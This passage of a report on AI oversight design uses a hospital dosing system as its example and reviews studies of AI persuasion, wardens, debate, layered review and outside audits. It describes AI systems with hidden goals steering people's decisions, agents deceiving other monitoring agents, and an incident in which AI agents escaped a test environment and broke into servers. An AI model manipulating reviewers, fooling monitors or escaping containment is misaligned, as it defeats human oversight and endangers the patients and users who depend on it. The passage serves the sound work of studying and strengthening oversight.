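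Reviewers would lose some of this information if a rule kept them away from everything they review. The hospital can avoid much of that loss because the nurse can watch a change of shift on the ward and talk to the staff without hearing the system's explanation of what happened.

Changing reviewers also makes decisions less predictable. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners were consistently tougher than others. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, report that a tough examiner leads banks to cut lending for years, and that banks may also cut lending in advance when they can't predict how strict supervision will be. Similarly, a hospital's patients could wait longer for a safe system because an unusually strict panel happened to review it.

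### Fixed terms, staggered terms and random assignment

The hospital could replace all five members together at the end of a fixed term, replace them one at a time, or draw a new panel at random for every case. The table assumes four hearings a year. For the random draw, it also assumes the hospital has three qualified people for each seat and picks one of them for each case.

| Arrangement | Hearings per person in five years | Members who also sat at the previous hearing | When the system can learn who will decide |
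|---|---|---|---|
| All five replaced every five years | 20 | Five, but none after a changeover | Years ahead |
| One of the five replaced each year | 20 | Five, or four after a changeover | Years ahead |
| New draw for each hearing | About 7 | 1.7 on average, and none 13% of the time | After it submits its analysis |

Staggered terms are better than replacing everyone together, because members serve just as long but the panel never loses all its experienced members at once. Gipper and colleagues' results support this, since handovers were more disruptive when several members of an audit team changed at the same time. The drawback is that a newcomer joins four people who may already trust the system too much, and may adopt their view.

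A random draw gives the best protection against a system that has learned to persuade particular people. If it can persuade three members of one panel, the chance that all three sit on the next is 3.7%. The hospital should draw the panel after the system has submitted its analysis, so that the system can't tailor it to particular members. The members then need enough time to read it. Few hospitals have 15 suitable people, though several could share a pool.

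Random draws also create a new way to cheat, because a developer that faces a different panel each time it reapplies can keep trying until it gets a lenient one. Repeat applications should therefore go back to the members who refused the system, who can check whether the developer has fixed the problems they found.

The best arrangement may differ between jobs. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and two years of dosing logs are probably at least as hard to learn. The hospital could keep the same person checking the logs for several years, while training a successor and having an outsider regularly recheck the work. It could draw the voting members at random for each case.

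## AI assistants that help reviewers resist persuasion

A hospital that can't find enough qualified people to rotate its panel could give an AI assistant to its five current members. The assistant could read all the dosing logs, which no member has time to do, and keep pace with a dosing system that answers in under a second. But the panel would have to trust one more AI system, and the dosing system might mislead the assistant too.

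### A warden that watches the conversation

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "warden", a second language model that follows a person's conversation with an AI system and privately warns the person about manipulation. The warden reads everything both sides write, but not the other system's private reasoning. Each time that system sends a message, the warden either stays silent or gives the person a risk level, a short explanation and one concrete suggestion. It can't block messages or talk to the other system, and the person still makes the decision. It has instructions to step in when it sees tactics such as false urgency, inconsistent claims, or pressure that grows after the person has resisted.

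In the human experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI system. They chose one of two job candidates, one of two business plans and one of three investment funds, and decided which of their files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants had a warden throughout and the others had none.

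The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced its success by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 with the files and 38 with the business plans. In the hiring task the reduction was only 19 points, which could be due to chance. Hiring is probably the closest of the four tasks to a review panel's work, since even an honest adviser has to discuss each candidate's weaknesses. The warden sometimes misclassified this discussion as steering.

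False alarms made some decisions worse. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. In the investment task, for example, the warden flagged honest advice about average returns as possible manipulation, which strengthened some participants' fear of the worst case. The drop was smaller with the files, because participants usually offered the assistant narrower access instead of refusing it.

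As a rough estimate from these figures, the warden does more good than harm when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative, if preventing a bad decision matters as much as losing a good one. For the hospital's statistician, who treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is about 6%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models also played the person. Two of the 14 scenarios resemble AI oversight. In one, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to release a model despite three unresolved test findings, and in the other, a confined AI system asks its safety operator for internet access. Across all scenarios, wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also cut the success rate of harmless agents by 14.8 percentage points. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time when the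 warden was no more capable than the model it protected, and 10.8% of the time when it was as capable as the manipulator.

Manipulators' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed alert. But telling the targets to be sceptical worked better than some wardens. The human experiment did not compare wardens with such an instruction, so a printed checklist might give reviewers part of the same benefit. The simulated targets also followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much they would help a nurse.

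The main weakness of this design for the hospital is that the warden has access only to the conversation. It might detect that the dosing system keeps mentioning late dose changes to a nurse who once lost a patient to one, but it could not detect that a calm, courteous safety analysis leaves out the patients with kidney failure. Such omissions may be the greater danger, because in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, psychological tactics did not increase the effect of a hidden aim. The hospital should also copy the warden's private warnings into the record, since a warning sent to the pharmacist may matter to the other four members.

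### Advice from several AI systems

If one assistant might be wrong, the hospital could consult several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people, who each made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and could then change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

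Before seeing any advice, participants were right about 64% of the time. Those with three advisers did better than those with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly better on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a strong effect. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when most of the advisers disagreed with their first answer.

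| What participants did | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer when all three advisers were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer when two advisers were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Switched to the correct answer when all three advisers gave it | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the correct answer when two advisers gave it | 46% | 31% | 37% |

People were much more likely to keep a correct answer when a single adviser took their side, just as a dissenting juror is more likely to hold out with an ally. But this support also made them less likely to accept a correction. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign whether the advisers agreed with each other, so some of the difference may be because the cases on which they agreed were easier or harder.

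When one of five advisers dissented, participants conformed less in the reoffending and dating tasks, and advice still improved accuracy. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy did not improve, and participants said the disagreement confused them. Giving the advisers human faces and names, which the researchers tried with 88 of the participants, made no difference to accuracy.

This is a reason for the hospital to use about three assistants and to show the panel where they disagree and why. The hospital should choose the assistants itself. These advisers made honest mistakes, but a developer that supplied all three could make them agree. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that anyone who can copy AI agents cheaply can create an artificial majority.

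### An AI system as the appointed challenger

An assistant that advises members doesn't help a member who already sees a problem but is afraid to mention it. If the kidney specialist is the nurse's superior, the nurse may keep quiet about the doubled doses. A group can appoint a devil's advocate to make disagreement feel more normal, and an AI system could fill that role.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, used GPT-4o to argue against the majority's view in group discussions among 48 people in Korea. Each group of three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The briefings gave seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. GPT-4o took part in one of each group's two discussions, posting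 a counterargument after about every eight messages.

With the AI challenger, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0. They did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a secret channel through which juniors could send objections to the AI. The AI reworded each message and posted it as its own opinion, mixed with counterarguments it had written. The seniors did not know about this. The study had 96 participants in 24 groups, half of which used the secret channel.

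The secret channel made the juniors feel less safe and more marginalised. Their feeling of safety averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 in discussions without AI. Some seniors said they had ignored the AI's points because they came from an AI. One junior had expected the opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, and felt intimidated when it didn't. Across the whole study, about 80% of the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference.

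The later of the two papers reporting good results for the ordinary AI challenger probably includes the earlier one's participants, because the juniors' safety scores with the challenger are identical in both (mean 4.08, standard deviation 2.15). Together, the papers therefore provide weaker evidence than two separate studies would. The tasks also had no right answer, so the researchers could measure whether juniors were more satisfied but not whether groups made better decisions.

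Older research on human groups suggests why a challenger may have limited influence. Lee and colleagues summarise findings that appointed devil's advocates often lack a real dissenting view and risk being shunned if they challenge powerful members. An AI has no career to lose, so only the first problem applies to it. By posting the junior's objection as its own, the AI may also have made a sincere objection look like an appointed one. Research cited by Cohen and Berryessa suggests that appointed dissent widens a discussion less than sincere dissent does.

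The hospital could therefore use an AI challenger to start an argument, but the panel should hear about the doubled doses from someone who saw them. If the nurse needs protection, the chair could read out the observation and attribute it to an unnamed member of staff. The panel would still know that it came from a person, although in a small hospital they might guess who.

### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

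If a challenger speaks only after every eighth message, the sender can still do most of the talking. AI debate instead gives two AI systems equal time to argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Courts use opposing advocates for a similar reason.

Two recent trials compared debate with advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. They could question the AI systems, which had access to reference sources.

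In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The 507 judges took part in five experiments, which included individual judgements and several ways of combining judges' opinions. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

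| Trial | Judges' accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

If the hospital's reviewers see only the dosing system's arguments, they may abandon correct answers. In the COVID-19 trial, judges kept a correct answer only 49.3% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges also did somewhat better with debate, but this difference could be due to chance.

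Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they combined several human judges' verdicts in a weighted vote after a debate. But when similar judges deliberated, a minority that started with the right answer gave in more often than a minority that started with the wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse panels. The study used AI judges as well as human ones, so this pattern may not hold for a panel of five people at a hospital.

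The hospital shouldn't use an AI as the judge, because debate did not reliably make the AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Even after a debate, the individual human judges were wrong about 30% of the time in one trial and 42% in the other. Debate reduces the danger of a one-sided presentation, but it can't replace checking. Its value also depends on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. An opposing system at the hospital would therefore need the logs, just as a human doubter would.

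### Training the reviewers

The hospital could also train its panel members before they encounter a persuasive system. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act out how a language model is trained. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. They also see examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and write persuasive messages.

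About half of the experiment's 274 participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then interacted with an AI system that asked for a donation to charity, sought money without naming a specific cause, or promoted certain hotels. The payments were hypothetical.

People who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). For someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded without the tutorial, this would lower the chance to about 37%.

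Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial seems to have produced general resistance more than an ability to tell good requests from bad ones. Trained participants did show some signs of discernment. They rated the hotel adviser as more truthful. Those who paid gave more to the charity than untrained payers ($72 against $63) and less to the system with no cause ($43 against $61), but the researchers report these amounts only descriptively. Scores for knowledge of AI rose, but they did not explain the fall in persuasion.

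Greater suspicion helps a review panel only if most of the proposals it stops are unsafe. A better test would give trained and untrained reviewers the same mixture of safe and unsafe files and count how often each group approves unsafe files or rejects safe ones. The hospital could train its panel the same way, using old cases whose outcomes are known and telling members after each one whether they were right.

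### When the assistant is fooled

The main objection to all these assistants is that a system that can persuade the pharmacist may also be able to persuade the pharmacist's assistant. A warden has to read everything the sender writes, so each message to the pharmacist is also a chance to influence the warden. In the warden experiments, the manipulators' standard instructions did not mention a warden, so the results are probably weak evidence about senders that know one is watching.

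*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI agents can defer to other agents that are wrong. In the simulations, one agent answered a question after reading the answers and reasons of five others, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading agents, but their accuracy fell sharply once there was a majority of three. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%.

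A single opponent could also lower accuracy by writing a longer argument. On questions where the text contained the answer, lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs cut one model's accuracy by about ten percentage points. A dosing system's safety analysis is far longer than three paragraphs.

The danger for a warden is probably smaller than these results suggest. Most of the models were small or are now old, although o4-mini, a model built for longer reasoning, showed a similar pattern. The deciding agent was also told to combine the other agents' views and base its answer on them, so it deferred partly because it was following instructions. A warden's job, by contrast, is to look for signs of manipulation in what it reads.

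Still, an assistant that is fooled only occasionally can do a lot of harm if all five members rely on it. In the earlier voting example, an unsafe dosing system has a 30% chance of persuading each member independently. Suppose a working assistant halves that chance to 15%, but an assistant fooled by the system endorses the system's analysis and raises it to 60%.

| Situation | Unsafe system approved by at least three of five | Approved by all five |
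|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 16.3% | 0.24% |
| Assistant works | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| Assistant is fooled | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| Assistant is fooled one time in ten | 9.2% | 0.78% |

With these invented numbers, an assistant that fails one time in ten makes a majority panel safer but more than triples the risk for a unanimous panel. The unanimous panel relies on five independent judgements, and sharing an assistant makes them less independent. The assistant reduces risk only if the sender fools it less than about 21% of the time under majority rule, or 3% under unanimity. Real members already share some errors, so a real unanimous panel would have less independence to lose than the one in the table.

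### A different developer, separate information and no vote

The hospital could try to reduce this risk by buying the assistant from a different developer. Ko and colleagues give some support for this, finding that in several tasks a Qwen model was misled more by another Qwen model than by GPT-4o, which is generally more capable. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of AI systems that debate and judge debates, similarly finds that strong agreement among AI judges partly reflects their shared model families.

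Choosing an assistant from a different developer is a sensible precaution against mistakes it might share with the system under review, though not a complete one, since developers may train their models on much of the same material. If a dosing system misjudges kidney patients because of something in its training, another model from the same family may make the same mistake without any instruction to mislead. In the human experiment, the warden more than halved the manipulator's success even though both were Gemini models, but the manipulator's hidden goal came from its instructions, which the warden did not share.

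Giving the assistant separate information would probably help more. It could calculate the harm rate from the logs before reading the dosing system's analysis, just as members write down their own judgements before a discussion. It could then compare its result with the system's, and a long argument would be less likely to shape its first answer. This works only if the logs are independent of the dosing system. If the system writes its own logs, the assistant should also check laboratory results, pharmacy records and a sample of patients' charts.

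Refusing the assistant a vote is easy and keeps responsibility with the five members, but it does little to limit the assistant's influence. The wardens had no vote either, but still changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. When the chair asks members what they took on trust, their answers should include the assistant's findings.

The hospital should measure how often the dosing system could fool a particular assistant, because none of these precautions shows that. Staff could remove some patients from one practice file, put a false total in another, and leave other files intact. They could then tell the dosing system that an assistant is watching and instruct it to win approval for every file. The assistant's misses and false alarms would show whether the panel is better off with it.

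## Layered review of AI systems in law and at AI companies

If the hospital's panel approves an unsafe dosing system, a second body might still stop it. Governments and AI companies already use this kind of layered review, which can require as few as two people.

### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight*, covers systems that identify people from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd with photographs in a database. It forbids an organisation to act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

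The rule covers only remote identification. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* gives the Act's definition as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition excludes systems that only verify that people are who they say they are. The European Commission's examples of covered systems include one that identifies someone by comparing a picture with an indexed collection from the internet. Its examples of systems that aren't covered include a camera at a stadium gate that looks for banned visitors, because visitors have to step in front of it. The Commission also leaves out some forensic tools that group similar faces within the material from one crime without matching them against an outside database.

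The Act also lets EU or national law waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the check is considered disproportionate. People can lose their freedom because of a false match in these areas, so the exception may remove the check where they need it most.

Nobody yet knows how well the rule works. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

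The rule's effect will depend largely on how "separately" is interpreted. Under the four-eyes principle that EDPS describes, there are two confirmations whether the second person reviews the first person's decision or judges without knowing it. Recital 73, one of the Act's explanatory notes, suggests a relaxed reading. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both confirmations. But a record of two confirmations doesn't show whether the second person looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer.

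Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, 1% of false matches get past both. If the second officer copies the first one's answer half the time, 5.5% do. Hiding the first answer until the second officer has decided would prevent this, but the same blurred image could still mislead both. One of them could check something other than the face, such as whether the person was in another city that day.

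The hospital equivalent would be two clinicians confirming every dose. But the panel is deciding whether to stop confirming each dose, which is closer to an AI company's decision to release a new model.

### Who approves a new model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides this decision among several groups. Staff write reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group, also made up of staff, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and they can act without waiting for the group. The board of directors can reverse their decision.

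Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members.

Anthropic's published reports show more clearly who challenges whom. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The report names four authors and two separate internal reviewers. Anthropic published the internal review alongside an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

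| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk case | Staff | Staff, named in the 2025 report |
| Who challenges it | Safety Advisory Group | Named internal reviewers, and METR |
| Who decides | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who stands above them | Board, which can reverse the decision | Board and trust, which must be informed |
| What outsiders see | Published test results | Public risk reports and METR's reviews |

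OpenAI's framework is clearer than Anthropic's report about who can overrule a decision, but less clear about who made the case and who criticised it. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy gave an outsider a veto, and the people who decide on a release at both companies also run the business that gains from it.

Internal reviewers may favor their employer's interests. EDPS describes field experiments on how well 1,400 professionals corrected biased AI recommendations on hiring and lending. Employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A hospital pharmacist whose manager has already announced the dosing system may feel a similar pull, so at least one layer of review should consist of people who don't work for the hospital or the developer.

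Anthropic has since changed its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the third version of the policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other safety measures that had cost the company money.

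A review is only advice if a bad result doesn't require any action. Some flexibility is useful because a company can't foresee every case, but the hospital should write down what a refusal will lead to before the hearing, while nobody knows whom it will inconvenience.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own family of models. Asking a model to criticise an assessment can reveal real mistakes, and publishing its answer lets others judge it. But the hospital should not count a review like this as a separate layer, because the sender would be commenting on its own application.

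### An outside reviewer with limited access

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of that August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covers the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions.

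METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But METR based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that other measures would probably limit the harm. If METR is right, the argument depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so the other claims provide less backup than they appear to, and the argument weakens with each more capable model.

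The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

The hospital will face a smaller version of this problem if the developer withholds details from the panel as trade secrets. At least one reviewer should read the complete file and tell the others whether the withheld details would change the conclusion, even if that reviewer can't disclose them.

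### Agreeing with the answer but not the reasons

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report said about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the way it framed questions. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

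If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In the May and October reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. A board that only counted approvals would miss the criticism. The hospital should ask an outside reviewer whether the dosing system is safe enough and, separately, whether the submitted analysis shows that it is. If the reviewer finds that the system is safe enough but the analysis doesn't show it, the panel shouldn't accept an analysis of the same quality for the next, more powerful version.

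### More access, but less to show for it in public

METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, such as that on computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

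The main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a related review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

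Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

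Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on reviewers' private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque opinions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) responds to this kind of concern that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company wants outside evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoning.

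Cotra's argument is stronger for a hospital than for an AI company. Even if a dosing system's source code is a trade secret, the hospital could publish the system's harm rates for different groups of patients while protecting individual records. People outside the panel could then recalculate the most important figures.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also set conditions for evaluators, including expertise in how model tests can go wrong and a ban on holding equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators also need expertise and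 tests that others can repeat.

Sharing an office for months could make reviewers reluctant to embarrass people they have come to like. A company also has some influence over a reviewer it doesn't pay if it can withdraw the reviewer's access. There is no evidence that either problem affected METR's findings, which included several that Anthropic had reason to dislike. The hospital could reduce both risks by fixing the length and terms of an outside review before it starts.

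### A dispute over talking to evaluators

An outside reviewer also depends on insiders who know where the problems are. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

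By the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

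The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

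EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the firings as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, so outsiders can't judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. A company needs to protect passwords, customers' data and the details of security flaws. But if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will say little, and the evaluator will learn mostly what managers choose to present.

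The hospital should settle this before an outside reviewer arrives. A written rule could allow any nurse or engineer to answer the reviewer's questions about patient safety, and list the few things they must leave out, such as patients' names. The reviewer could keep the record of these conversations. If a manager thinks someone has disclosed too much, a person with no stake in the dosing system should decide what happens next.

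### Audits required by law

METR reviewed these companies with their cooperation, and a company could refuse to cooperate with a stricter reviewer. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will remove part of that choice by requiring large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

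How much these audits achieve will depend on who appoints and pays the auditors, as the experiment in Gujarat showed, and on what the auditors have to check. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test its policy requires, even if those tests are poor at detecting danger. Relatedly, Cotra worries that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or disprove.

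An annual audit is also infrequent for software that changes every few weeks. It could expose a company that routinely ignores its own rules, but another body would still have to examine each important release before patients or customers depend on it.

### When every layer reads the same record

Suppose a dosing system has to pass the hospital's panel, an outside evaluator and a regulator, and each misses 10% of unsafe systems. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of unsafe systems get past all three (0.1³), and the hospital might reasonably feel safe.

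But all three may be reading the same safety analysis, written by the dosing system. If the analysis hides the flaw, they will all miss it. In the extreme case, their mistakes coincide completely and 10% of unsafe systems get through, the same share as with only one check. This is the same problem as correlated error within a panel, but it occurs between institutions.

The table shows some cases in between, where each check still misses 10% of unsafe systems overall. Some of those misses happen because no one can see the flaw from the record, and the rest are independent.

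| Unsafe systems whose flaw the record hides | Share that gets past one check | Past three checks | Past five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If only one flaw in a hundred is missing from the record, three checks let through more than ten times as many unsafe systems as we would expect if the checks failed independently, and adding two more checks makes almost no difference.

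A check that uses different evidence helps much more, even if it is less reliable. In the row where 5% of flaws don't show up in the record, suppose a fourth reviewer ignores the analysis and samples patients' charts, missing 30% of unsafe systems independently of the others. The share of unsafe systems that gets past everyone would fall from 5.01% to 1.5%. Adding two careful readers of the analysis instead would leave it at 5.00%.

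METR's reviews differ in the same way. The October review relied on Anthropic's own report, so METR could find weak reasoning but was unlikely to find an omission. For the May review, METR also used its own tests, and for the November assessment its staff could question people and examine internal data. Before adding a layer of review, the hospital should therefore ask what the new reviewers will look at that earlier ones did not.

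### What extra layers cost

Every layer that can stop an unsafe system can also stop a safe one. If each of three checks independently refuses 10% of safe systems, 27% of safe systems fail at least one check. An appeal could reverse some of these refusals, if the people who hear it look at new evidence and don't just give the developer a second chance to persuade someone.

Layers also take time. Three four-week reviews take twelve weeks in sequence, but only four if they run at the same time. Running them together also keeps reviewers from copying an earlier verdict, but a regulator may then spend a month on a system that the hospital's panel would have refused in the first week. The hospital could run the reviews together when a change would help many patients soon, and in sequence when the change can wait.

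People may also check less carefully when they know that others will check too. Suppose the reviewers in each of three layers grow careless and miss 30% of unsafe systems. If the layers still judge independently, 2.7% of unsafe systems get past all three. That is far worse than the 0.1% that three careful layers would miss, but better than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss. But if the second and third layers approve whatever the first has approved, 30% get through, and the hospital would do better with one careful reviewer.

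To prevent this, the reviewers at each layer could sign for particular facts. The statistician might vouch for the harm rate, and the outside evaluator might confirm that they traced every patient missing from the tables. This would also make it easier to learn from a failure. EDPS warns that organisations often blame the operator after an accident and overlook poor training, bad procedures or pressure from managers. For example, if the statistician had only an afternoon to check two years of logs, the hospital should look at who set that deadline.

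Reviewers also need permission to overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Officially, an adviser checked every decision and could overrule the algorithm, but EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

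Approval by habit is a particular danger for the last layer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposed systems are unsafe, each layer catches 90% of the unsafe systems it sees, and no layer refuses a safe one. The first layer sees 300 unsafe systems, the second sees 30, and the third sees three among the 703 systems that reach it. If the third layer reviews four systems a year, it will see an unsafe one about once in 59 years, so its members could approve every system without reading the proposal and still have an almost perfect record.

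Airport screeners have a similar problem because they rarely see a real weapon. EDPS describes a technique called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The hospital could use its practice files the same way. The last reviewers need these files most, because the better the earlier layers work, the fewer real mistakes reach those reviewers.
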